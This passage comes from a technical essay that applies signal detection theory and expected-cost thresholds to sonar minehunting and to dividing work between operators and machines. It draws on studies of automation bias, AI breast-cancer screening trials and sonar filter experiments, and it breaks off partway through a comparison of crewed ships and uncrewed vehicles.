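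The formula assigns no cost to correct decisions, even though destroying a mine takes time and explosives. *Finding the Optimal Threshold*, a statistics paper, gives a fuller version with a cost for each of the four outcomes. Only two differences affect the best threshold: the cost of a miss minus that of a hit, and the cost of a false alarm minus that of a correct rejection. If a miss costs 1,050 units and a hit costs 50, *C<sub>m</sub>* is therefore 1,000. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) justifies counting only the cost of mistakes on similar grounds, since the relative difference is usually what matters. This simplification fails when a planner compares the total with a budget, because the budget also has to cover the cost of destroying the mines.

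In a hypothetical bay, 10 of 1,000 contacts are mines, so *p* is 0.01. A missed mine costs 1,000 units and a false alarm costs 5. The detector has three settings, and divers who inspect a contact always recognise a mine. The table compares these settings with ignoring every contact and with inspecting every contact.

| Policy | Detection | False alarm | Mines missed | Needless inspections | Cost per contact |
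|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every contact | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Strict setting | 70% | 5% | 3 | about 50 | 3.25 |
| Middling setting | 90% | 20% | 1 | 198 | 1.99 |
| Lax setting | 97% | 50% | 0.3 | 495 | 2.78 |
| Inspect every contact | 100% | 100% | 0 | 990 | 4.95 |

The middle setting has the lowest cost, although it sends the divers to 198 harmless objects to find nine mines. If a false alarm cost 1 unit instead of 5, the lax setting would have the lowest cost, at about 0.80 units per contact against 1.20 for the middle one. The navy should then switch to the lax setting, even though the detector itself would be unchanged.

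Plain accuracy, the share of contacts that the detector classifies correctly, gives a very different ranking. Ignoring every contact is 99% accurate because 99% of the contacts are harmless, yet this policy has the highest cost in the table. The middling setting is only about 80% accurate. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy is a proper measure of cost only when the two kinds of error are equally bad. They also found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed. A navy choosing software from published results may therefore find an accuracy figure that has little relation to the cost of the software's mistakes.

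A planner should estimate the share of mines as carefully as the costs. de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026), in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection under Scale Mixtures of Skew-Normal*, use the same cost formula for medical tests. They warn that the share of sick people must come from the population the test will serve, since researchers often choose how many sick people to include in a study. The San Diego brain-signal experiment had one mine for every three images. A planner who applied that share to the invented bay would conclude that divers should inspect every contact, and would spend 4,950 units instead of 1,990.

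### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold a little raises the probability of detection by a small amount, Δ*P<sub>D</sub>*, and the probability of false alarm by another, Δ*P<sub>FA</sub>*. The extra detections save *p* × *C<sub>m</sub>* × Δ*P<sub>D</sub>* per contact, and the extra false alarms cost (1 − *p*) × *C<sub>f</sub>* × Δ*P<sub>FA</sub>*. It pays to keep lowering the threshold until the saving no longer exceeds the cost. At that point

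$$\frac{\Delta P_D}{\Delta P_{FA}} = \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_f}{C_m}$$

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. The curve is steep at strict thresholds, where a few more false alarms bring many more detections, and flattens as the threshold loosens. A high value on the right-hand side therefore means the threshold should be strict.

In the invented bay, the right-hand side, which is the required slope, is 99 × 5/1,000, or about 0.5. Moving from the strict to the middling setting raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 15, a slope of 1.33, so the move is worthwhile. Moving from the middling to the lax setting raises the detection rate by 7 points and the false alarm rate by 30, a slope of 0.23, so that move isn't worthwhile. If each false alarm counts as 1 unit instead of 5, the required slope falls to about 0.1 and both moves are worthwhile.

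The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives a medical example of how strongly the share of targets affects the best threshold. Early detection of a disease adds half a year to a patient's life, while a false alarm takes 0.05 years from a healthy person's life because of the risks of surgery. If 10% of the people screened have the disease, the required slope is 0.9, and the best threshold catches 80% of cases with a false-alarm probability of 17%. If only 1% have it, the slope rises to 9.9, and the best threshold catches just 42% of cases with a false-alarm probability of 1%, even though the test and the harm from each error are the same.

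De Paula and colleagues proved that the slope rule identifies a single lowest-cost threshold if a higher score always means stronger evidence of a target and the required slope lies within the range the curve covers. Two bell curves of equal width meet the first condition. If one bell curve is much wider than the other, more than one threshold may have the required slope, and the planner has to compare their costs.

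Nobody knows *p* before a search, since part of the search's purpose is to find it. In the invented bay, the middle setting is best if the share of mines is between about one contact in 270 and one in 48. If the first inspections turn up many more mines than that, the crew should lower the threshold and recheck the contacts it has dismissed.

### When responsibility is too great

A detector has too much responsibility if the cost of its mistakes exceeds an acceptable limit even at the best threshold. Suppose the navy will accept mistakes costing 1,500 units in the invented bay, or 1.5 per contact. The best threshold still gives a cost of 1.99 per contact, so adjusting the threshold cannot restore balance.

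The same calculation gives the ability that the job requires. On the simple bell-curve model, the evidence from clutter peaks at 0 and the evidence from mines peaks at d′. The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold equals the height of the mine curve divided by the height of the clutter curve at that point. Setting this ratio equal to the required slope, *s*, puts the best threshold at

$$t = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln s}{d'}$$

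The next table uses this threshold for detectors of different abilities, with the costs and share of mines in the invented bay.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Detection | False alarm | Cost per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89% | 39% | 3.04 |
| 2.0 | 91% | 26% | 2.16 |
| 2.5 | 94% | 17% | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 96% | 10% | 0.92 |

The costs, the share of mines and the acceptable limit together set the minimum d′ the job needs, which puts responsibility and ability on one scale. This job needs a d′ of about 2.5, and the detector with three settings falls short at roughly 2. Because the principle can be stated in terms of d′, a trial could prove it wrong.

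The formula can't determine the limit, so people have to judge where to set it. An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. A search that costs 1,500 units every time can have the same expected cost as one that usually costs almost nothing but occasionally loses a ship, and few commanders would consider them equivalent. A navy may reasonably also limit the chance that any mine remains in the channel.

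### When responsibility is too small

A detector has too little responsibility if its alarms never change what anyone does. This can happen when operators habitually switch an alarm off, or acknowledge it and carry on as before. A navy can check for this by comparing the crew's inspections with the alarms. If the crew would have inspected the same contacts anyway, the alarms have no effect.

Costs can also make a good detector not worth using. Without a detector, the best policy for the invented bay is to inspect everything, which costs 4.95 per contact. Using the detector at its middling setting reduces that to 1.99, so it is worth having only if it costs less than 2.96 per contact to run.

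Suppose a fast underwater camera cuts the cost of a false alarm to 0.5 units. Inspecting everything would then cost about 0.50 units per contact, compared with 0.55 at the detector's best setting, so the crew should inspect every contact and disregard the alarms. If a false alarm instead costs 150 units, ignoring everything costs 10 units per contact, compared with 10.4 at the strict setting. The crew should then not act on the alarms at all, though a navy in that position would probably look for another route.

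### Restoring balance by lowering the stakes

If a detection task carries too much responsibility, a navy can improve the detector or change the task to reduce that responsibility. Raising d′ from 2 to 2.5 may take years of research or a new sonar. Allen and Kessel pointed out that changing the task may be easier, for example by routing ships around areas of heavy clutter.

Suppose a different channel through the invented bay holds the same 10 mines but only 290 harmless objects instead of 990. The required slope falls from 0.5 to about 0.15, which makes the lax setting the best one. Its mistakes cost 1,025 units in total, well below the limit of 1,500, even though the navy has not improved the detector. It also misses fewer mines, because having fewer harmless objects justifies a lower threshold.

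The cost *per contact* rises in this example, from 1.99 to about 3.42, because mines make up a larger share of a much shorter list. Planners comparing routes should therefore multiply the expected cost by the number of contacts, add the cost of the detour, and set the limit for the whole job. Here the new route stays within the limit only if the detour costs less than 475 units.

Their air-defence example works in much the same way. If commanders keep friendly traffic out of a defended zone, almost anything that enters is hostile, so the detector no longer needs to be very good at telling friends from enemies. To use invented numbers, suppose a detector wrongly marks 2% of friendly aircraft as hostile. It would make ten such errors a week if 500 friendly flights crossed the zone weekly, but only about one every ten weeks if five did.

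Each of those errors is still as terrible as before. When hostile aircraft make up a larger share of the traffic, the threshold that minimises expected loss is lower, so the detector is more likely to mark any particular friendly aircraft that strays into the zone, such as one with a broken radio, as hostile. Keeping traffic out reduces the total danger only if the exclusion works well enough to outweigh this added risk.

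Reducing the harm that a detection error can cause is often the cheaper remedy, and a designer who thinks only about the software is unlikely to consider it. But it shifts part of the burden to people who have to take a longer route or stay out of an area, and a fair calculation has to include that burden.

### Why a fixed false-alarm rate may be the wrong target

A footnote in the 2002 paper describes maximising detection at a fixed false-alarm rate as a way to minimise cost. This works only if the chosen rate suits the costs and the share of mines. In the invented bay, a navy that fixed the rate at 5% would get the strict setting, with a cost of 3.25 per contact, 63% more than necessary. Fixing it at 20% would give the lowest-cost setting, but the navy would need either luck or the cost calculation to choose that rate.

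Statisticians call the fixed-rate approach Neyman–Pearson classification. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, distinguishes it from cost-sensitive classification. The first minimises one kind of error subject to a limit on the other, while the second minimises a weighted total of both. The footnote is right about a narrower comparison, between two detectors with the same false-alarm rate, because the one that finds more mines has a lower weighted total, whatever the weights.

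The best argument for fixing a rate is that nobody can measure exactly how much harm the errors do. Huang (2026) makes this argument for disease screening in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, because some consequences of a wrong result, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify precisely. Doctors therefore set a minimum accuracy for one group, the sick or the healthy, and are as accurate as they can be for the other. A navy could similarly insist on finding at least 90% of mines and then keep false alarms as low as possible.

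Insisting on a fixed false-alarm rate implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody states it. At the invented bay's share of mines, the strict setting is the best choice only if a missed mine is between about 7 and 74 times as bad as a false alarm. A navy that insists on a 5% false-alarm rate is therefore acting as if avoiding a missed mine were never worth more than about 74 needless inspections. Its officers may well disagree with that limit when they see it written down.

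Fixing a rate makes more sense when it reflects a real limit on resources. If the divers have time for only 60 inspections, they can manage the 57 or so that the strict setting requires, but not the 207 that the middling setting requires. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions like these, which share a fixed quota, from decisions that people can make independently. Even with a fixed rate, a detector may miss its target. In Huang's simulations, classifiers fitted by one standard method to catch 95% of cases in the training data caught fewer than 95% of new cases on average, so a planner should leave some margin.

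### How far to trust the inputs

The consequences of errors are easiest to estimate when both kinds of error affect the same owner soon after they happen. *Use of a low-cost forward-looking sonar for collision avoidance in small AUVs* (2023) describes small underwater vehicles in this position. The software compares five possible actions, such as going straight on or turning left, and chooses the one with the lowest expected loss. It assigns the same loss to a collision whichever action leads to it, and bases the loss for an unnecessary manoeuvre on what it adds to the planned path. In minehunting, by contrast, a false alarm wastes the crew's own time, but a missed mine may sink somebody else's ship weeks later.

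Naval personnel have disagreed even about whether false contacts are more serious in wartime or peacetime. In *Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting*, Wylie and Mackie (1972) surveyed 99 officers and 119 sonar operators who hunted submarines from 20 American destroyers. Each person ranked 17 peacetime and wartime scenarios twice, first by how serious a missed contact would be and then by how serious a false contact would be. They agreed closely about missed contacts. But 55% ranked false contacts as most serious in the wartime scenarios, 28% ranked them as least serious there, and 17% followed no pattern. Wylie and Mackie partly blamed training, which had covered false contacts superficially even though they were the most frequent occurrence in most such operations. The survey is old and concerns submarines, but it suggests that asking experienced people for a value of *C<sub>f</sub>*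 may produce incompatible answers.

Flores and colleagues recommend judging a classifier over a plausible range of cost ratios when nobody knows the exact ratio. This works well for choosing the threshold in the invented bay. The middle setting has the lowest cost whenever a miss costs between about 74 and 424 times as much as a false alarm, so officers whose estimates range from 100 to 400 can agree on that setting.

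It works less well for deciding whether the detector is good enough. With a false alarm still at 5 units, a ratio of 100 gives an expected cost of 1.49 per contact, just inside the limit of 1.5. A ratio of 400 gives 2.99, about twice the limit. The same officers would therefore agree on how to set the detector but could disagree about whether to use it. Expected cost gives the balance principle the definition it lacked, but doesn't settle a case in which the answer depends on a guess. If plausible ratios give different answers, the planner should report the range of ratios and avoid relying on the detector until somebody can narrow that range.

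Another difficulty is that the formula treats ability and stakes as separate inputs, but people, unlike machines, may detect better when they believe the stakes are higher. In a second study, Wylie and Mackie had 18 experienced operators search simulated sonar displays for about three hours in what was plainly a civilian experiment. A week later, a Navy commander in uniform told the same operators that the displays held recent data and that estimates of the Soviet threat depended on accurate reports. For one type of sonar signal, false reports fell by 50%, correct reports fell by only 4%, and sensitivity rose by 35%. For the other, false reports fell by 31%, correct reports rose by 20%, and sensitivity rose by 64%.

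Both sessions in fact used the same displays, and every operator did the low-stakes session first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Nobody told the operators their scores, which limits what they could have learned. If even half of the effect is real, a test that operators regard as unimportant will underestimate what they can do on a mission, and a comparison based on it will favour the machine.

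## Choosing a role for the machine short of replacement

In the most common arrangement, an operator and a machine search the same sonar images. The machine marks suspicious objects, and the operator judges every mark while also searching the rest of the image. An alarm matters only if the operator agrees with it, and the absence of an alarm changes nothing because the operator looks everywhere anyway. Allen and Kessel concluded that this leaves the machine with no responsibility of its own. The operator still has to do the whole job and must also check the alarms.

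This diagnosis is a little too strong, because an alarm can point to a mine that the operator overlooked. In the earlier example, a machine with a d′ of 2 raises about 167 alarms among 10 mines and 1,000 harmless objects. If the operator would find nine of the mines unaided, the machine has an 84% chance of marking the tenth, so the operator judges about 200 alarms for each extra mine.

That may still be worthwhile. If judging an alarm costs half a unit and a missed mine costs 1,000, the operator's judgments cost about 84 units in total and save about 840, provided that the operator recognises the mine once the alarm points to it. But operators see a long run of useless alarms and never learn which mine they would have missed, so they understandably switch the alarms off, even where that is a mistake.

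### Three other jobs for the machine

Allen and Kessel proposed three alternatives, in each of which the machine does something that the operator isn't already doing.

| Job | What the machine does | The machine's responsibility | Where the threshold belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a specific weakness | Searches where the operator does badly, or thins out the data beforehand | Any mine in its share of the data | Wherever the costs of errors in that share put it, which is very low for a filter |
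| Supply analysis tools | Enhances, measures and compares images, without alarms | The accuracy of what it displays | There is no threshold |
| Keep the operator alert | Gives a bored operator something to respond to | The operator's attention | Wherever it produces prompts at a useful rate |

A machine that compensates for an operator's weakness needs to be good only at the part of the job it takes over. In Barrett's survey, some people almost never found the smallest object. A program that looked only for small objects could help such an operator even if it performed badly at everything else, and it would raise far fewer alarms than a program that looked for every kind of mine. To identify the operator's weakness, the designer has to test the operator as well as the software.

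Analysis tools leave detection entirely to the operator. One simple tool uses the length of an object's shadow to work out its height. If the sonar is at altitude *H* above a flat seabed, the object is at horizontal distance *R* and its shadow has length *L*, similar triangles give

$$h = \frac{H \times L}{R + L}$$

If a sonar 10 metres above the seabed shows an object 45 metres away with a shadow 5 metres long, the object is 1 metre tall. An operator looking for a type of mine half a metre high can probably dismiss it. In *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, Liechty (2019) tested a similar division in simulated luggage screening, between an "input aid", which helps people gather information, and an "output aid", which supports the decision itself. A shadow calculator is an input aid and an alarm is an output aid. A poor tool can still mislead, for instance by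 smoothing away a faint shadow, but an operator who distrusts it can go back to the original image.

Keeping the operator alert matters because mines are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects, imitating airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues traced much of this difference to a stricter threshold for reporting a target, with little loss of sensitivity.

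The best threshold for reporting a mine is stricter when mines make up a smaller share of contacts. Prompts that make mines seem more common will loosen the operator's threshold, producing more detections and more false alarms. They help only if boredom or the rarity of mines has made the operator stricter than the consequences of misses and false alarms justify.

A designer can choose the rate of prompts. If an operator examines 100 contacts an hour and needs about six prompts an hour, the threshold should be set to mark about 6% of contacts. But nearly all of those marks will be on harmless objects, and the operator may soon stop responding to them. Many airports avoid this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. A navy could do the same with the simulated mines that Guerneve and colleagues use to test software. This would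 give the operator targets to find and let the navy measure how well the operator performs late in a watch.

### A filter ahead of the operator

Of the ways a machine can cover a weakness, filtering gives it the most responsibility. A submerged vehicle usually communicates by sound, and the link is too slow to carry complete sonar images. The vehicle can send small pictures of selected objects, so its software decides what the operator will see. Even when all the data reach the ship, there may be too much for one person to examine.

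Suppose the filter passes 98% of mines and 40% of harmless objects. An operator then examines what is left, with a probability of detection of 90% and a probability of false alarm of 5%. If their errors are independent, the pair reports an object only when both do, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P_D = 0.98 \times 0.90 = 0.882 \qquad P_{FA} = 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.02$$

The filter removes 60% of the harmless objects and cuts false alarms by the same share, but it also loses about 2% of the mines the operator would have found. The table applies these figures to the invented bay, with 10 mines among 1,000 contacts and a cost of 1,000 units for a miss and 5 for a false alarm. In the last two rows, the operator uses the lowest-cost threshold under the simple bell-curve model.

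| Arrangement | Objects the operator examines | Mines found | False alarms | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 1,000 | 9.0 | 50 | 1,248 |
| Filter, then operator | 406 | 8.8 | 20 | 1,279 |
| Operator alone, best threshold | 1,000 | 9.6 | 110 | 990 |
| Filter, then operator, best threshold | 406 | 9.6 | 71 | 774 |

If the operator keeps the same threshold for calling an object a mine, the filter slightly increases the losses from mistakes, and only the saving in work can justify it. The larger benefit comes from lowering that threshold. Mines make up 1% of the original contacts but 2.4% of those that pass the filter, so a doubtful object deserves more suspicion. A navy that installs a filter without retraining its operators would miss most of this benefit.

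The filter's threshold has to be very low, because its false alarms lead only to a further look, while nobody sees a mine that it discards. If a look counts as a loss of 0.1 units, the slope rule puts the filter's threshold where the ROC curve has a slope of about 0.04, compared with 0.5 for a detector whose alarms send divers straight into the water.

The assumption of independent errors is convenient but probably false, because a mine half buried in mud is hard for both detectors to find, and both may mistake a mine-shaped rock for a mine. For this filter and operator, the effect on detection is small. The pair finds 90% of mines if the filter loses only those the operator would have missed, and 88% if it loses only those the operator would have found.

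False alarms are much more sensitive to correlation. If every rock that fools the operator also passes the filter, the pair's false-alarm probability stays at 5% and the filter prevents none of the 50 false alarms, though it still saves the operator 594 looks. The operator's false-alarm rate on the remaining harmless objects is then 12.5%, because the filter has removed the easy ones. A rate measured on unfiltered images may be badly wrong for filtered ones.

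Correlation has a different effect if the pair reports an object whenever either of them does. With independent errors, these two detectors would together miss 0.2% of the mines. If the filter's misses were all among the operator's, they would miss 2%. Their false-alarm probability would be between 40% and 45%. Few crews could therefore use this arrangement with a filter set so low.

Breast screening offers a real example with figures close to the invented ones. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that ran a commercial AI model on 30,724 three-dimensional breast X-rays. Sending radiologists only the examinations the model rated high-risk could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

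People had already found those cancers, so the 2.7% directly measures the share of human detections that the filter would lose. Multiplying the radiologists' detection rate by 97.3% gives the combined rate without assuming independence, provided that the radiologists read the remaining examinations as well as before. A navy could get the equivalent figure by running a filter over images that its operators have already searched. The study was retrospective, though, so it couldn't show how radiologists would behave once they knew that a filter had removed some examinations.

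### Experiments with sonar images

Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014), in *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, tried several divisions of labour on images from a real mine search at sea, with people acting as operators. They reported recognition performance as a function of operator effort, which is sensible because two arrangements may find the same mines while one requires more than twice as many looks. They argued that navies could adopt their strategies in existing manual systems with minimal cost, effort and risk, for potentially significant gains.

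At the Belgian Royal Military Academy, Tellez divided the work by the difficulty of the seabed. The images came from mine countermeasures exercises off the Belgian coast, between the Thornton and Goote banks, and included both sidescan and synthetic aperture sonar. Lacunarity, a measure of how unevenly gaps occur in a texture, separated difficult seabed from easy seabed. A follow-up, *Underwater threat recognition* (Lopera Tellez, 2019), also took account of image resolution, with pixels of up to 5 centimetres, 5 to 10 centimetres, and more than 10. Both papers concluded that the operator was useful in the recognition process and that algorithms could extend what people did.

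Dividing the search between operator and machine can find more mines when each is better on a different kind of seabed. Suppose five mines lie on sand and five among ripples. At the same false-alarm rate, the operator finds 90% of the mines on sand and 80% of those among ripples, while the machine finds 95% and 60%. The operator alone would find 8.5 mines on average and the machine alone 7.75. If the machine takes the sand and the operator takes the ripples, they find 8.75, and the operator has half as much seabed to search. The gain of a quarter of a mine is modest, so the saving in work is probably the better reason for the split. If the machine were better on both kinds of seabed, giving the ripples to the operator would mean finding fewer mines.

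This arrangement depends on having a good map of the seabed. Guerneve and colleagues developed terrain software that lets an operator merge groups of similar patches into whatever classes the job needs, such as easy and difficult. The software can label an area by majority vote or by the greatest difficulty found there. The second rule is more cautious for dividing work because it gives the operator more of the doubtful ground. Outside sonar experts confirmed that the software's labels matched the operators' on real images from several missions.

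The San Diego experiment tested an unusual kind of filter. Barngrover and colleagues used a face-finding technique, like the one in the Canadian program, to pick out possible mines. They then showed volunteers small pictures of these objects, five per second. Each volunteer wore a headset with nine electrodes, and software converted the brain signals into a score for how interesting each picture was. The volunteers didn't press a button or say what they had seen.

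Without the filter, the researchers cut each sonar image into sixteen pieces. Six volunteers did poorly on these, probably because a fifth of a second is too short to search such a large area. Filtering consistently improved the results, but a person and the software together did not always do better than the software alone. The researchers tried three thresholds for the filter, based on how many neighbouring detections an object needed to pass.

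| Neighbouring detections required | Mines the filter found | Its false alarms per square kilometre | Volunteers who clearly improved on the software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 146 | 0 of 13 |
| 2 | 96% | 28 | 1 of 6 |
| 4 | 90% | 11 | 2 of 5 |

Even in the first row, several volunteers removed many false alarms while keeping most of the detections, but over the whole curve the software did better without them. The strictest filter gave the best combined results, although it threw away about 10% of the mines, which no volunteer could recover. This seems to conflict with the advice to set a filter's threshold low. It may be because a volunteer who has a fifth of a second per picture is a fairly weak second detector and does better with fewer distractions. Some of the improvement may also come from who took part, since the five volunteers in the last row were not in the other rows.

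The filter also made mines too common for the brain-signal method, which works best when about 4% of the pictures show a target. A third of the pictures that passed the strictest filter showed one, so the researchers added 2,985 pictures of empty seabed to the 415 that had passed. At five pictures per second, this increased the viewing time from less than a minute and a half to more than eleven minutes. Mines would be rarer on a real mission, so fewer empty pictures might be needed. Nobody would know the right number in advance, however, so the researchers suggested adding more and repeating the run if a viewer responded strongly to too many pictures.

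In a final version, a third program combined the filter's measurements of each object with the brain scores of five or six people. It did better than both the filter alone and the best single volunteer. The researchers trained this program on half of the new images, whereas the filter had learned from an older set, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. The method also takes more of people's time, since several of them have to look at the same picture.

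### When the aid is wrong

An operator who can see the machine's marks may search less carefully where there are none. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with prompts from detection software. The researchers chose the cases so that the software's output was wrong for half the cancers. Nineteen other readers examined the same mammograms without the software. The readers with prompts found fewer cancers on average, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had not marked correctly.

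Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a large effect with more recent technology in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, and showed them a suggestion for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Grading suspicion is harder than deciding whether to raise an alarm, but operators of mine-detection software are very unlikely to be immune to this effect.

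Neither experiment had a realistic share of errors, so they show what happens when an aid fails but not whether the aid is worth having. Even a perfectly rational operator would miss more mines when the machine missed them. Suppose an operator and a machine each have a d′ of 2, find 84% of mines, give false alarms on 16% of harmless objects, and make independent errors. An alarm from the machine multiplies the odds that an object is a mine by about five, and silence divides them by about five. An operator whose threshold was optimal before the machine responded should lower it by about 0.8 standard deviations after an alarm and raise it by the same amount after silence.

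The operator now finds 97% of the mines that the machine marks but only 57% of those it misses. Overall, the pair finds 90% of the mines with false alarms on 10% of the harmless objects, which is better than either could do alone. The drop from 84% to 57% on the machine's misses is part of a trade-off that improves overall performance, though it would look alarming in an experiment. It would be over-reliance if the operator shifted their threshold further than the machine's record justifies.

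*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that people shift their threshold in the direction of the aid's verdict, but less than they should. This fits poorly with the mammography results. Perhaps people distrust a plain yes-or-no alarm and give more authority to something described as AI, especially after it has been right ten times in a row. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell whether this is the reason.

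A more reliable aid changes people's behaviour too. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (2007), Setter, Marciano and colleagues had 12 expert analysts examine radar images on which software had marked possible targets. When the software was more reliable, the analysts found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Lowering their threshold for reporting a target would have the same effect, so higher hit rates alone don't show that the aid made the analysts better at telling targets from clutter.

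### A large trial of a carefully chosen role

The strongest evidence for a machine in a supporting role comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

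In the balance principle's terms, the AI's first job carried limited responsibility. If it wrongly rated an examination as low-risk, the woman lost a second reader, but one radiologist still looked at the images. The earlier Norwegian proposal would give the AI far more responsibility, because no radiologist would see the examinations it rated as low-risk.

| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
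|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds, or within two years of the last scheduled one, after screening failed to find them. The researchers had to wait for these cancers to appear before they could count what screening had missed. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth. It met the trial's preset standard of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

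The improvement in detection is clearer. Since the false-alarm rate was the same in both groups, a change of threshold can't explain it. On the simple bell-curve model, d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. The gain appeared across ages and breast densities, and for invasive cancers but not for non-invasive ones.

Earlier results from the trial showed that the radiologists also did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). Lead author Jessie Gommers said the findings could justify using AI to relieve pressure on radiologists and free them for other work (AJMC, 2026).

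The Swedish trial had much better results than the 2011 study, in which older mammogram software did not improve detection. Both the software and its role had changed between the two studies, so comparing them can't separate the effects of those changes. The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from sorting the examinations and how much from marking suspicious areas. In November 2026, England launched a £10 million trial that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

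MASAI's success may not be typical of people working with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. It also fell short on tasks that required a decision.

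In nearly all of these experiments, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. This is very close to the arrangement Allen and Kessel criticised, so the average is weak evidence about roles that divide the work between person and machine. But it suggests that the usual arrangement will do worse relative to software alone as software improves. If a network classifies sonar contacts better than the operator does, letting the operator overrule any alarm may well remove more correct alarms than false ones.

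### Measuring the pair

Dekker and Woods object in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002) that introducing a machine changes people's strengths and weaknesses, and this objection applies to all these roles. They argue that designers should ask how people and machines can work well together, since dividing up the tasks doesn't settle that. "MABA-MABA" refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

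The objection applies to the filter calculation, which assumed that the operator's figures of 90% and 5% would stay the same once the filter was added. They might change because the operator now sees only the harder clutter, may assume that anything on the screen is probably a mine, and no longer gets practice on complete images. If the balance principle requires designers to match responsibilities to fixed abilities, Dekker and Woods have found a serious fault in it.

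The best reply is to treat the pair as a single detector. The definition of a detector allows this, since a pair has its own ROC curve and its alarms have costs. Testers can measure the pair in the arrangement the navy plans to use and compare the cost of its mistakes with the acceptable limit. MASAI did something similar for breast screening by comparing two complete arrangements instead of trying to predict one from separate tests of radiologists and software. Testers should run the test after operators have used the machine for some time and repeat it when the software changes.

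A single score for the pair isn't enough, though, because it can hide a dependence on the machine. The pair's probability of detection has two parts:

$$P_{\text{pair}} = P_M \times P_{\text{marked}} + (1-P_M) \times P_{\text{unmarked}}$$

Here *P<sub>M</sub>* is the share of mines that the machine marks, and *P<sub>marked</sub>* and *P<sub>unmarked</sub>* are the shares of marked and unmarked mines that the operator reports. In the example of the sensible operator, these values are 84%, 97% and 57%, so the operator and machine together detect 90% of mines.

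Suppose the ship moves to an unfamiliar seabed where the machine marks only 40% of mines, and nobody tells the operator. If the operator keeps responding to the marks in the same way, the pair finds about 73% of the mines, compared with 84% for the operator alone. On these figures, the machine helps the operator find more mines only if it marks at least 69% of them. The pair suited the old seabed, but on the new one the machine influences the operator more than its ability warrants. Testers therefore need to apply the principle to each member as well as to the pair.

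Measuring the second part takes many mines. If the machine marks 84 of the 100 mines in a test, the margin of error for the operator's performance on the other 16 is about 24 percentage points. Testers can add mines that they know the machine will miss, much as Alberdi and colleagues did with cancers, and then use the machine's ordinary miss rate to calculate the pair's score. Too many of these mines would lead operators to distrust the machine, so it is better to spread them over a long trial.

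During a mission, software that inserts simulated mines can estimate *P<sub>M</sub>* for each part of the seabed. Where *P<sub>M</sub>* is too low, the operator has good reason to ignore the marks or switch them off.

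## Deciding whether a less able machine should replace people in danger

A crewed minehunter has to work in or near mined water, so the search itself can kill people. The cost calculations above left that danger out. Under Allen and Kessel's replacement condition, it can justify using a less able machine if keeping people clear lowers the total costs and risks enough. If only casualties count, the condition for each mine is

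$$q\,L_s > (P_H - P_M)\,r\,L_t$$

The left-hand side is the harm to the search crew that the machine prevents, where *q* is the chance that a mine strikes the search ship and *L<sub>s</sub>* is the number of casualties if it does. The right-hand side is the harm to later traffic that the machine adds. The crewed ship finds a share *P<sub>H</sub>* of the mines, and the machine finds a smaller share *P<sub>M</sub>*. Each mine left behind has a chance *r* of striking a later ship, causing *L<sub>t</sub>* casualties.

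Suppose a channel holds 20 mines. A crewed ship would find 90% of them, and an uncrewed underwater vehicle that analyzes its own sonar images would find 75%. Each mine has a 0.5% chance of striking the crewed ship and causing 10 casualties. Each missed mine has a 10% chance of striking later traffic and causing 5 casualties.

| | Crewed ship | Vehicle |
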